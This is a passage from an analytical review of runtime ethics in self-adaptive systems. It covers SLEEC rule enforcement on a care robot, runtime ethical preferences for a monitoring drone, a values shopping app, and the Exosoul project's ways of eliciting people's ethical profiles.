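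The robot is in the "critical" region whenever a rule requires it to do something, which is less alarming than the word suggests. For example, one of the nine rules requires the robot to greet a patient who is ready to train, so the robot enters the critical region when a patient arrives ready.

The definition of the respectful region is a more serious problem, because SLEEC@run.time uses the same rules to determine both when a remedy is needed and what it should be. In the pillbox, these are separate. The safety condition is that interfering medicines must not overlap, and the remedy is to skip a pill, so an engineer can check whether skipping it prevented the overlap. With SLEEC@run.time, for example, a patient may finish every repetition but hurt a shoulder. The training rule requires the robot to show the next exercise, and once it does, it counts as back in the respectful region, provided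 the rule set is complete. If the rule set has a gap here, the robot was in the disregarding region all along. The robot's behaviour and logs would be identical in both cases.

Completeness is a strong assumption for any rule set. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances, and they list the question of when a SLEEC rule set is sufficient as an open problem.

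A smaller difficulty is that fulfilling an obligation doesn't always end the situation that triggered it. A request for data ends once the robot answers it, but after the robot alerts a nurse, the patient's shoulder still hurts and the patient is still not exercising, so the rule's conditions still hold. Whether the robot returns to the respectful region then depends on the nurse.

### From the camera to the robot's voice

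Suppose a patient who should do ten squats stops after eight. The robot's camera counts the squats, and the enforcement software's monitor collects the count through the robot's interfaces. Part of the monitor then translates the count into the rules' terms, so eight squats become "fewer repetitions than expected: true". The monitor also records that the patient is not exercising, has not yet been encouraged and has no physical problems. Because a condition has changed, the monitor triggers the enforcer.

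The enforcer does the analysis and planning in this MAPE-K loop. It passes the conditions to a program that runs the rules as an Abstract State Machine, a formal model of computation whose states can hold any kind of structured data. At each step, the machine applies rules of the form "if this condition holds, make these updates". De Sanctis and colleagues write each SLEEC rule as a chain of such conditions, following the nested reading explained earlier. Here, the patient has stopped after too few repetitions and has not yet been encouraged, so the program outputs the obligation to encourage the patient.

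The executor turns that obligation into tasks the robot can carry out, such as speaking a sentence of encouragement to the patient. Once the robot can safely change its plan, its behaviour manager puts these tasks ahead of those already planned.

In this design, the Abstract State Machine that engineers analyse is also the program that runs, so nobody has to translate the checked rules into ordinary code and risk changing them. The robot's other adaptations, such as recovering from faults or replanning its mission, stay outside the enforcer and can use any method, including machine learning. De Sanctis and colleagues want this separation so that the ethical requirements can change independently of the rest.

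Some ethical choices are made where few stakeholders would look. Before a training session, the robot's behaviour depends partly on whether the room is "too warm", which the model defines as 26°C or more. Whoever chose that threshold decided when the robot asks a patient who wants the door closed about leaving it open. Someone also has to decide how old a recorded consent may be. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people may renew consent over days or weeks, while a robot's sensing and decision cycles take fractions of a second.

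The enforcer also works one step at a time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that when a supervisor filters a learning agent's actions, an action can be legal now and still lead to an unavoidable violation later. The environmental monitoring drone could lawfully fly out to a distant reserve and then have only enough battery to return low over people's gardens. A rule against flying over the gardens would take effect too late to help. Ethics enforceability rules out such dead ends by definition, but the enforcer doesn't check for them in advance. De Sanctis and colleagues leave the connection between obligations and planning to future work.

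### Loading a new set of rules

A group of ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in the setting, whom De Sanctis and colleagues call SLEEC experts, revises the rules, rather than the robot itself. "Symptoms or signals" from any stage, including operation, may prompt them to reconsider. They then repeat the rule-writing process, and engineers analyse the result. The analysis tools run the model on random inputs, look for rules that can never take effect, and check statements that must always be true, such as that the robot is never obliged to open the door and obliged to close it at the same time. The software then uploads the new model to the program that runs the rules, without stopping the robot.

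Replacing explicit rules during operation goes further than the earlier work on safety. Bonfanti and colleagues' prototype let people change the blocking conditions while the system ran, but they described changing the repair rules during operation as an open challenge. They also warned that new requirements may need new ways of observing the system. The heatwave problem is easy because the drone already measures temperature, but a rule about nesting birds would need new equipment.

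However, De Sanctis and colleagues do not report a test in which the rules changed in the middle of a task. They loaded many rule sets one after another to measure speed, but each was for a fresh batch of tests. Changing rules is awkward when the old and new ones overlap. For example, one of the robot's rules gives it five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently for a meal, after which it must alert a nurse. If uploading a new rule set in the third minute reset the clock unnoticed, the alert could be delayed, which matters for a patient with diabetes who is late for a meal.

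Calinescu and colleagues also favour replaceable rules. In their process, the rules act as guardrails outside the agent's main logic, so engineers can update them after a change in consent or emergency procedures without fully retraining the agent. But the process also uses the rules to design the agent's training data. After an update, the agent would presumably keep proposing actions that suited the old rules, and the guardrails would block those that broke the new ones. This might be safe, but it could make the agent rather clumsy at providing care.

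Making rules easy to replace also makes them easy to corrupt. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrates this with two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The human had to go to one of two buttons, and only the other robot had information about which was correct. That robot predicted the results of five possible actions, scored each by how well the human would do, and waved its arms when the human headed for the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When the score counted only the robot's own success, the robot went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the robot directed the human to the wrong button.

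They considered making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. Their robot's ethics was a line of code that they edited between experiments. An enforcer that accepts new rules over a network while it runs is easier to attack, so the upload needs at least as much protection as the robot's motors.

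### The evaluation

De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated the rules by interviewing experts, and the software by running it.

According to GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, the project's page of code and data, the four interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, and the team chose the experts partly because they were available and had worked with it before. This is a reasonable way to find people who can spot a badly formed SLEEC rule, but it makes the interviews a weak test of whether the rules suit a rehabilitation centre.

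The data-sharing rule has an exception that bans sharing a patient's data without consent. The experts disagreed over whether this exception protects autonomy or merely reflects the law. De Sanctis and colleagues had first linked it to autonomy, but they sided with the one expert who saw it as a legal requirement, and the final table lists privacy instead of autonomy.

The robot does the same thing whichever label is right, but anyone who replaces the rule during operation needs to know why it exists. If the law requires the exception, it belongs to hard ethics, and no patient's preference can remove it. If the exception is there to respect the patient's choices, a patient who wants a husband or wife to see the exercise results every week has a good case for changing how it works.

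To test the software, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases. Each gave random values to the conditions in the nine rules and listed the obligations that should follow. A test program simulated the robot's sensors and actuators, and the enforcer produced the correct obligations in all 750 cases.

It was also quick, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds, and a maximum of 104, between a simulated change and the obligation's arrival at the robot. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average. The enforcer accounted for more than half of the delay. De Sanctis and colleagues attribute this mainly to updating its data and calling the separate program that runs the rules. The test program ran on a small wheeled robot with a cheap computer, while the enforcement software ran on a powerful workstation nearby.

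To test how the method handles more rules, they generated 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but about half of the rule sets still took less than 300 milliseconds. The largest set they found in the literature, for a car, has 39 rules, and an artificial set of about that size took 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore not a serious objection to enforcing such rules, at least for a care robot.

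Finally, De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI showed an exercise on its screen and, when the rule's conditions were met, asked the user how to proceed. The prototype did not yet implement time limits on obligations, so it could not have enforced the rule about waking a patient within five minutes. The demonstration shows that the software can control a real robot, but they did not study how patients respond to it.

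### What a perfect score means

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude from the 750 matches that their system is effective at enforcing ethical principles "defined as SLEEC rules". They worked out the expected answers from the rules and the SLEEC semantics, so the tests show that the software follows its rules faithfully, but cruel rules could also have produced 750 matches. The tests compared only obligations, so they are not evidence that anyone was better off afterwards.

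In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish showing that an ethical machine implements its ethical theory or rules correctly from showing that they are the right ones. They use an embarrassing example of their own to explain why they think it is not enough for stakeholders to read the rules and sign them off.

Dennis and Fisher's team built a smart home that reasoned with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. Each value looks harmless, but under this principle they prevented the house from evacuating people if a fire broke out in the dark. People could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on,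 so evacuation depended on a bad consequence. The principle ruled it out even though evacuating had a total value of +9. The team could not at first agree on how to fix this.

The software had followed its theory perfectly. The fault was exposed by an expectation from outside the theory, that a house on fire should evacuate people by day or by night. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking scenarios like this, where people know the right answer independently of the rules.

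The care robot could benefit from some of these checks. Before a training session, if a patient is ready and wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open. The published rule ends with an exception: unless permission was not asked, in which case the robot does nothing. Read literally, this means a robot that has not yet asked never will, so the session doesn't start and the patient is left waiting in a warm room. The exception was probably meant to say "unless permission was already asked". Three of the four experts helped revise the rule. If the executable model contained the same mistake, tests based on the rule's wording would still have passed.

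A nurse who had never seen the rules could have caught this by describing a warm room and a shy patient and saying what the robot should do. Fifty such scenarios would be better evidence of acceptable behaviour than another 750 generated tests. The team could also rerun them before uploading any replacement rules.

### Rules for individual people

De Sanctis and colleagues' two papers on SLEEC@run.time differ in emphasis on whether the rules can be personal. In the shorter paper, they write that SLEEC rules "do not encode individual user preferences or personal moral judgments" and reflect socially recognised values. In the longer one, they suggest that people could update the rules to suit the values and preferences of individual users or groups.

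The nine rules allow for some preferences that the team foresaw. For example, the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired, unless that patient prefers to exercise in silence. But if a patient wants something that no condition covers, such as encouragement from a particular nurse and never from a machine, the experts have to write a new rule.

Computing time would not prevent them from doing so. The nine rules contain 23 clauses. If a centre gave each of 20 patients a separate copy and loaded them all at once, the rule engine would have to handle 460 clauses, which would probably take somewhat less than a second, based on the published figures. Loading only the present patient's rules would be faster still. The experts' time is scarcer. Bringing together ethicists, lawyers and engineers makes sense for a rule that will govern hundreds of patients, but is hard to justify for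 a rule that covers one patient's dislike of being cheered on.

De Sanctis and colleagues also suggest that the robot and the user could negotiate, either over the obligation itself or over the tasks that carry it out, though they have not built this. Negotiation might help with the rule on snacks, under which the robot explains to a patient who asks for food outside mealtimes why they can't eat, unless their glucose is low. The team lists this in its table as detracting from the patient's dignity and autonomy. Negotiating over how the robot explains the refusal seems harmless, but negotiating over the refusal itself would make the rule only a starting point for bargaining. The experts would have to decide beforehand which obligations are negotiable, since few people would want a visitor to be able to bargain with the robot over a patient's medical records.

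Even with negotiation, this approach relies on somebody noticing that the rules no longer fit. Suppose a resident who never minded the monitoring drone becomes uneasy about its camera after a burglary. The drone will keep following its existing rules until the resident complains, the complaint reaches the experts, and they agree that it justifies a new rule.

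## The case for treating ethical preferences as runtime requirements

The resident became uneasy about the drone after a burglary, not after finding a mistake in its rules. The experts may have written good rules for the village as it was, and most neighbours may still be happy with them. Autili and colleagues think such changes of heart are normal, and they want the system to detect changes in people's ethical preferences and revise its requirements while it runs.

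### The argument

Their target is earlier work that builds the ethics in before deployment, as rules, rankings or a chosen moral theory. They think this work assumes that people's ethical expectations are stable, similar from person to person, and foreseeable. Their argument against it goes roughly like this:

1. Within the limits of hard ethics, several courses of action are often defensible, and the law doesn't choose between them.
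2. People differ over which of these they prefer.
3. A person's preferences change with circumstances and over time.
4. Nobody can find out all of these preferences before deployment.
5. So any ethical configuration that designers fix in advance will sooner or later be wrong for someone.
6. Self-adaptive systems already have a loop that monitors conditions and changes behaviour during operation.
7. So these systems should treat ethical preferences as runtime requirements. Where preferences conflict, they should negotiate a trade-off among the people affected.

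The first four premises are plausible, at least for a machine like the drone. The step from 5 to 7 is harder to justify. A fixed configuration may well go wrong for someone, but a system that misreads people could do more harm than an outdated rule. The argument needs a further premise, that a running system can learn people's preferences accurately enough for its revisions to be improvements. Autili and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and they include how to do it among their open questions. They also want runtime reasoning to complement regulation and design-time ethical analysis.

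### Why asking people isn't always enough

Autili and colleagues trace ethical uncertainty to three sources. First, designers can observe only part of what stakeholders expect. A conservation agency will send someone to a workshop, but a person who walks through the reserve twice a year probably won't come. Second, expectations depend on circumstances, such as the season or how close the drone is to houses. Third, people's views vary, and they may interpret the same principle differently.

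Ethical uncertainty differs from an ordinary gap in a specification because it involves ambiguity. If the engineers of Weyns's health service don't know how many failed calls are acceptable, they can ask the hospital, and an answer of "10%" closes the gap. But suppose a resident tells the drone's operators not to film the garden. On the way to the reserve, the drone's camera sweeps across the garden, and the software blurs those frames before storing them. The resident may think that the drone filmed the garden and the operators may think that it didn't, even if they agree on every fact. Autili and colleagues write that this kind of uncertainty remains "even when such requirements are explicitly stated".

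It also causes trouble for the MAPE-K loop. An analyser can check a failure rate against a limit, but it has no such test for whether a flight was too intrusive, so it may be unable to determine when to adapt or whether an adaptation worked.

The contrast with ordinary requirements is slightly overstated, though. Engineers often deal with vague requirements, and Sawyer and colleagues designed RELAX to express ones like "as early as possible". Usually a customer can say what the words meant. The resident has the same authority over the request about the garden. The operators can ask the resident whether blurred frames count as filming, and the answer settles what the resident wants.

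Asking what a requirement means helps much less when several people share it. If the agency, the operators and the village have all agreed to "acceptable disturbance", none of them can settle its meaning for the others. Ethical uncertainty differs most from ordinary vagueness in these cases, but software also has the least authority in them to choose an interpretation by itself.

### Ethical meta-requirements for the drone

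If designers can't specify the right behaviour in advance, Autili and colleagues want them to specify how the system should find it. They call these specifications ethical meta-requirements, which are set at design time and cover how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces ethical preferences. The architecture would include "empty slots" for runtime ethical reasoning.

They describe what meta-requirements should cover but don't write any out. A small set for the drone might be:

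1. **Feedback.** Anyone who lives under a flight path or visits the reserve can state a preference online, by phone or at the village hall. It takes effect before the next flight. If the software infers a preference from someone's behaviour, nothing changes until that person confirms it.
2. **Records.** The system stores each preference with its date, the places, seasons and times of day it covers, and whether the person stated it or the software inferred it.
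3. **Conflict.** Before each flight, the analyser looks for a flight plan that satisfies every preference that applies. If it finds none, it reports a conflict.
4. **Waiting.** Until the conflict is over, the drone stays out of the disputed area.
5. **Fixed limits.** No preference or agreement can change airspace restrictions, the minimum height over people, the battery reserve for landing, or duties under data protection law. The loop can read these limits but can't edit them.

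The test for conflict can be exact. Let H be the set of flight plans that the drone can carry out within the fixed limits. Let p₁ to pₙ be the preferences that apply to the flight, and S(pᵢ) the set of plans that satisfy preference pᵢ. If H contains at least one plan, there is a conflict when:

H ∩ S(p₁) ∩ … ∩ S(pₙ) = ∅

If H is empty, the drone has no permissible flight and stays on the ground, whatever anyone prefers.

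Some apparent conflicts between values are partly due to limited equipment. Suppose the agency wants a survey of a nesting site this week, and the resident who had the burglary wants the camera to stay at least 200 metres from the house. The only route within the battery's range passes 150 metres from the house, so no plan satisfies both preferences. If the operators then fit a larger battery, a longer route becomes feasible and the conflict disappears, although neither party has changed its mind.

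This test treats each preference as either satisfied or not, which Autili and colleagues think is often unrealistic. If the resident asks for "as little filming as possible", someone has to decide how little is enough. A strict threshold would make the analyser report a conflict before almost every flight, while a loose one might mean it never reports any. So whoever sets the threshold also decides how often anyone consults the village.

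The fixed limits, including legal ones that the loop cannot edit, also need interpretation. For example, the GDPR may be unclear on whether a blurred picture of a garden is still personal data.

Autili and colleagues turn these problems into a research agenda with two questions in each of five directions: representing ethical preferences as runtime requirements, reasoning under uncertainty, detecting and resolving conflicts, negotiating, and keeping records that auditors can inspect. One question is how a system can update its ethical requirements from feedback without allowing manipulation or violating privacy. This will be difficult for the drone, which can't respect residents' privacy wishes without collecting information about them.

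They say that they propose no concrete solution. They plan to build the mechanisms and then test them with simulations, controlled experiments, case studies and, where appropriate, user studies. For now, they support their position with an argument that uses an imagined drone as its example.

### The values shopping basket

*Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) applies a related idea in a much easier setting. It describes a working prototype of a mobile app that helps people buy food in line with their values. The paper uses "values" to mean life goals that are important to a person, which is broader than what engineers mean by ethical preferences.

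Like Sawyer and colleagues, they want to leave some decisions until the software is in use. This is less because the environment changes than because, they think, people understand their values better after making choices and reflecting on them. When researchers ask about values at design time, people often give generic answers, which may reveal little about what they actually do.

The app, called the values shopping basket, covers the values of culture, sustainability and social good. The user first has to make these more concrete. Culture becomes a list of dietary requirements, such as halal, vegetarian or no caffeine. Sustainability becomes attributes like organic farming, recyclable packaging and travel distance, and social good includes fair trade and charity funding. The user rates the importance of each sustainability and social good attribute on a ten-point scale, or gives a measure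 such as a maximum distance. Two people who share a value can therefore mean different things by it. One might accept food that has travelled at most 500 miles, and another might accept up to 12,000. Users can also make some attributes hard constraints.

The app then compares products with these statements. For culture, it checks the ingredients. For the other two values, it calculates a weighted average. Bennaceur and colleagues don't give a formula, but if wᵢ is the user's score for attribute i, and sᵢ is 1 when a product has that attribute and 0 when it doesn't, a simple version would be:

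score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a shopper in Britain gives organic farming 9 points, a journey of under 1,500 miles 8 points and recyclable packaging 3 points. Organic apples from New Zealand in a cardboard tray score (9 + 3)/20 = 0.6. Local apples that are neither organic nor in recyclable packaging score 8/20 = 0.4. The shopper may be surprised that the New Zealand apples are the better match, and may decide that distance should have been a hard constraint.

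The app is meant to produce that surprise, but the surprise also illustrates Sawyer and colleagues' complaint that a single total hides the conflict between objectives. The app partly avoids this problem by scoring the three values separately and searching for products that do well on all of them. Within sustainability, however, good packaging can still make up for a long journey.

The app also keeps a history of purchases and works out how well they fit the user's stated values. When it finds a mismatch, it informs the user and recommends products that fit better. It can do this for a single purchase, or invite the user to think about a pattern over many purchases. The user then has three options:

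- do nothing, and go on buying the same things;
- follow the recommendation and change the behaviour, perhaps by no longer buying food from far away;
- change the stated value, perhaps by raising the maximum distance.

Bennaceur and colleagues treat all three as legitimate. A mismatch may be acceptable, for example when someone who generally buys local food makes an exception for wine. They also acknowledge that cost and availability affect what people buy. If a shopper who values organic food buys the cheapest apples in the week before payday, they have not necessarily learned anything about their values.

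The app follows the MAPE-K loop but replaces the usual execution step with reflection by the user. It monitors purchases, analyses how well they match the user's stated values, and plans recommendations. The software adapts its advice, but the user decides whether to change their shopping or their stated values.

### Testing with shoppers

Bennaceur and colleagues used the app to develop their framework and as a proof of concept, but reported no user study. There seems to be no published trial since then. Bennaceur's profile page for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference held that October, lists Values@Runtime only as work from 2023. So nobody has shown that the basket leads people to reflect on their values, let alone that they reflect well. When the app came out, many questions about reflecting on values were also unexplored, according to *Value Reflection* (Lee and Law, 2023).

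The nearest evidence comes from an earlier, different shopping app. Asikis, Klinglmayr and colleagues tested it in a supermarket in Estonia and another in Austria between May and November 2018 (*How value-sensitive design can empower sustainable consumption*, 2021). Shoppers set their preferences about the environment, social conditions, health and quality on sliders from 0 to 10. As they walked along the shelves, the app rated nearby products by how well the products matched these preferences, and shoppers could see the reasons for each rating.

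The analysis covered 148 shoppers in Estonia and 30 in Austria who saw products' ratings before buying them. Asikis and colleagues used earlier purchases and data on similar customers to predict what these shoppers would have bought without the app. The shoppers spent more than predicted on products rated above 5, by 36.7% in Estonia and 41% in Austria.

That is a large effect in real shops, but it probably overstates the app's likely effect on the general public. The supermarkets and project staff recruited 392 people with coupons worth up to €100, and fewer than half of them were in the analysis. People who look at ratings before they buy are likely to care most about them.

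On average, most preference scores stayed where shoppers had first set them. People who began with neutral scores tended to raise them, and people who began with the highest scores moved back slightly towards the middle, especially in Austria. Asikis and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the ratings matched what shoppers expected. It is also possible that few shoppers thought about the sliders again.

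On either reading, the shoppers' purchases changed more than their stated preferences. This is mild evidence against the idea that systems need to keep updating their record of people's ethical preferences. The evidence would be stronger if the shoppers had faced an event like a burglary or a drone flying overhead, and if the preferences had not been about their own groceries, which may be unusually steady.

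### Who keeps the decision

Autili and colleagues and Bennaceur and colleagues both take people's values into account, but they give people very different roles. The drone would reason about residents' preferences and negotiate among them before flying. The shopping app leaves the reasoning to the shopper, who pays for the apples and can revise a value or ignore the advice.

The shopping app's approach is safer because if the software misunderstands someone, it only makes a bad recommendation. But the approach depends on the choice belonging to one person with time to think. Thirty households can't each have the final say over a single flight path, and they can't all stop to consider it whenever the wind changes.

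A system can influence people even when it leaves the decision to them. *Is Downloading this App Consistent with my Values?* (2021) considers a privacy assistant that interrupts people who are about to download an app. New information in the notice might lead a user to revise their values, which would support their autonomy. But a user whose values haven't changed, and who still wants the app, might give up because of the extra notice, and would then be acting against their own values because of a tool meant to protect them. This analysis uses imagined users rather than experimental data, but the same thing could happen to a shopper who puts the wine back out of embarrassment.

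Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024), in *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, sketch an intermediate approach. Their example is a robot that helps register and assess patients in a hospital's emergency department. Each patient fully controls a piece of software called a "Connector", which holds the patient's soft ethics and negotiates on the patient's behalf. A patient could, for example, choose to let elderly patients with similar needs go first. A separate "Mediator" checks hard ethics and looks for trade-offs, and an outside body audits the whole arrangement.

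Boltz and colleagues, who include Andrea Zisman from the shopping basket work, present the design as a complement to Values@Runtime. The patient would control a representative instead of making every decision. That seems sensible in an emergency department, where someone with chest pain would find it hard to reflect on fairness. But the patient also has to trust the Connector to detect when its model is out of date. Boltz and colleagues make this one of its functions, but they had not built it.

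### Would exceptions and settings be enough?

Someone who prefers fixed rules could accept everything Autili and colleagues say about disagreement and still reply that the drone just needs better rules. If one household wants more low flights for conservation and another wants none, every flight plan will disappoint one of them, whether designers chose it last year or software chose it this morning. Disagreement alone is a reason to have a fair way of settling conflicts, which people could agree on before deployment. The case for revising requirements during operation has to come from change and ignorance.

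Exceptions and settings can handle much of this change. A rule can include conditions for season, place and time of day. The resident who had the burglary could use a settings page to change the camera's minimum distance from 50 metres to 200. Neither approach requires the software to reason about ethics or a committee to meet.

If the drone checks that setting before every flight, the setting is already a runtime requirement. So the dispute is partly about how much the software should do beyond obeying the settings.

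A runtime system could ask fewer questions. Suppose preferences about the drone depend on the four seasons, three kinds of place, whether it is day or night, and whether there is a village event. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 situations, or 1,440 answers for 30 households. Few people would fill in a form with 48 questions, and many of the situations might never arise. Designers could shorten the form by grouping situations, but they would have to guess which differences matter to people. A system that asks about a situation only when it is about to occur avoids most of this work. This seems a better argument for eliciting preferences at runtime than the fact that people disagree.

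Settings also fail when designers leave out an option that someone needs. Silva Junior and colleagues accept that the implications of a value often emerge only after deployment, and their study of the body sensor network shows how an option can go missing. Two requirements engineering experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict over outdoor tracking of patients who have switched to partial monitoring. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function, so the group removed the restriction on outdoor tracking and decided that the system should anonymise the data and change how it sends them.

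This may be a reasonable compromise, but no patient took part in the session. A patient who withdraws consent to outdoor tracking might expect the tracking to stop, not to continue anonymously. Adding exceptions to the rules won't fix this until somebody finds out that patients object. A system that elicited preferences during operation could detect the problem from the first patient who objected. It still couldn't turn off the sensors, but it could notify the patient of this, and the patient could take them off.

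Runtime elicitation also has limits because, as Sawyer and colleagues warn, there are scenarios that designers can't even frame. The drone's designers know that privacy, noise and birds will matter, but not how much, to whom or when. The system could learn these details as it runs. But if residents began to worry that insurers would buy the drone's pictures of their roofs, the system would have no way to record this concern or act on it until people changed the design.

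### Are meta-requirements just fixed ethics again?

The five meta-requirements for the drone are ethical choices too, and someone has to make them before the first flight. Keeping the drone out of a disputed area favours residents who want fewer flights over the agency that wants data. Ignoring inferred preferences until people confirm them favours people who answer messages. The list also omits how to weigh opinions. Suppose one household sends 40 complaints while 29 others each send one message in support. The result is 40 to 29 against the drone if messages are counted, but 29 to 1 in favour if households are counted.

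The original argument also seems to apply to meta-requirements. People disagree about fair procedures and change their minds about them, and designers can't foresee all of their views, so any fixed set would eventually be wrong for someone.

Autili and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that the choice of participants, how the system represents them, what information it discloses and which negotiation protocol it uses affect legitimacy, fairness and trust. They don't say who should make these choices or how.

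One of their good answers is that they never proposed to do without design-time ethics. That is true, but it makes their position less of a break with the others than the phrase "from rules to runtime reasoning" suggests. Designers would still settle some of the ethics in advance, and the disagreement would be over which part.

They could also say that procedures are easier to agree on than outcomes. Neighbours who want different things often accept a vote. Townsend and colleagues similarly hope that an inclusive process will make SLEEC rules legitimate. But people may not agree on a procedure for the drone, since the agency might want expertise to count for more while residents insist on one household, one vote.

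The most convincing answer is to let people revise the meta-requirements too, but more slowly and outside the software, for instance at a yearly village meeting. Somebody must then decide who may attend and vote, so the regress ends with people and institutions rather than with a perfect rule. This problem isn't unique to runtime reasoning, because somebody also had to choose who would help write the SLEEC rules.

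There is still the practical disadvantage that a resident can read "the drone stays 50 metres from houses" and object the same day, but would find it much harder to foresee the effects of "the system acts on an inferred preference only after the person confirms it". Dennis and Fisher advise checking a machine's ethics against concrete scenarios, which would help here. Before the first flight, the village could work through what the drone would do about the resident who was burgled, a walker who never states a preference, and the household with 40 complaints.

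## Can ethical preferences be elicited and represented reliably?

A drone that adapts to residents' preferences needs accurate information about those preferences. Much of the work on collecting it comes from Exosoul, a project at the University of L'Aquila in Italy. Its researchers want to give people a "software exoskeleton", a program that deals with websites, apps and machines on their behalf and according to their ethics. The program needs an ethical profile, a machine-readable record of the person's ethical preferences. The researchers have tried quite different ways of producing one.

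### Profiles from personality tests

In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) started with existing psychological scales. They planned to give each new user a ready-made profile and then refine it through feedback. They recruited 330 people aged 18 to 35 from the university and removed 13 outliers, leaving 317.

Participants rated statements from 1 to 5 on seven scales. Two scales measured the ethics positions of idealism (one should never harm others) and relativism (right and wrong depend on the situation and the society). Four measured the personality traits of honesty-humility, conscientiousness, narcissism, and Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate people). The last measured normativism, a worldview that puts external norms such as law and order first.

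A clustering algorithm then grouped people with similar scores into a "virtuous" cluster of 210 and an "opportunist" cluster of 107. The opportunists scored much higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. The team also tried four clusters, to match a theory with four moral types, and got 86 "legalists", 79 "sensible" people, 77 opportunists and 75 virtuous people.

The questionnaire also asked how often participants did things such as use a friend's photo without permission, run unlicensed software or read a website's privacy policy. Opportunists reported more privacy violations, more copyright infringement and less caution. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are too small to predict much about an individual. The published statistics imply that the division into two clusters accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported privacy violations, 9% for copyright and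 2% for caution. Using four clusters barely helped, and three of the four did not differ from one another in privacy violations.

Alfieri and colleagues also report that their analysis classified 98% of people correctly. The analysis assigned people to the two clusters using the same seven scores that had defined those clusters, so the result does not show that the scores predict behaviour.

Even the 8% may be an overestimate, because people reported both their personality and their behaviour in one sitting. Someone who admits to manipulating others may also be more willing to admit to copying software.

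### Thirteen everyday dilemmas

The project changed course within a year. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) attributed the change to the "poor predictive powers" of the earlier results. They had concluded that calling someone an idealist or a Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what that person would do in a particular case. They also thought such labels were judgemental.

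Their new questionnaire describes thirteen everyday dilemmas and asks participants whether they would take a certain action in each. In one, the queue machine at a post office breaks down as you are leaving, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Do you stop and help? In another, a private park has trees with ripe fruit, the gate is open, and nobody is around. Do you go in and steal some? Participants then rate from 1 to 5 how much each of four factors influenced their choice: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their personal experiences, and respect for the law.

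Of the 122 people who took part in a first round, 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average. That is a lot of time to ask of everyone who lives under a flight path.

Of the 88 people, 76 refused the fruit, and they rated respect for the law 4.04 on average. Alfieri and colleagues take this as a sign that the dilemma tests respect for the law, as they intended. But those who refused rated personal experience almost as high, at 4.01. Personal experience scored high in nearly all the published results, whatever people chose. For example, it averaged 4.43 among those who would not warn an acquaintance about a damaging lie and 4.20 among those who would. Alfieri and colleagues accept that this scale is not very informative and plan to replace it with two others, one for how gratifying the choice is and one for how it makes the person look.

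They did not test whether the answers predict anything. A prediction would have to beat a simple alternative, which is to guess that everyone does what most people do. The published figures allow this calculation for five of the dilemmas:

- 83 of the 88 would not hack their exam grades;
- 78 would not give money to Wikipedia;
- 76 would leave the fruit;
- 74 would warn the acquaintance;
- 70 would urge a roommate to shower less during water rationing.

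A program that always guessed the majority answer, without using any information about the individual, would be right 381 times out of 440 (87%). That leaves little room for a profile to do better, although the other eight dilemmas may divide people more evenly.

### Recording a disposition

An answer about fruit is of little use to a digital assistant unless it also applies to other situations. Donati and colleagues try to generalize the answer by recording it as a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is a standard example from philosophy. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it on a hard floor, even if nobody ever does. In the same way, a helpful person would help if someone needed it.

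In their model, the questionnaire's designer first describes each dilemma in a form that a computer can use. The world setting is a list of statements that are true or false. For the fruit dilemma, the statements are that the property is private, nobody is watching, there is a barrier to entry, the barrier is open, and something desirable is inside.

The designer also gives each possible action a denotation, a moral description made of four numbers from 1 to 5. The numbers represent consequences for others, consequences for oneself, compliance with social norms (which replace "the law" from the questionnaire), and compliance with personal experience. In this setting, taking a fruit has the denotation (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it has (5, 2, 5, 4).

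The user then chooses an action and justifies it on the same four scales. Suppose a user takes the fruit and gives the justification (1, 5, 1, 5). The software checks whether this is consistent with the designer's denotation by comparing the two sets of numbers, U and V, with a measure called the Jaccard–Ruzicka index:

similarity = Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ)

The smaller number in each pair is 1, 4, 1 and 3, which add up to 9. The larger is 1, 5, 1 and 5, which add up to 12. The similarity is therefore 9/12 = 0.75. In the published example the threshold is 0.7, so the answer counts as consistent and the software records a disposition:

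(fruit setting, {(1, 4, 1, 3), (5, 2, 5, 4)}) ↦ (1, 4, 1, 3)

The record means that when this person has to choose between these two kinds of action in a setting like this one, they tend to choose the first. It contains no reference to fruit, so it could in principle apply to other things.

If the similarity is too low, the software records nothing. This check is meant to remove answers that don't fit the intended meaning of the dilemma. In an earlier version of the model, presented in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*, Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) assumed that some "oracle" could do this.

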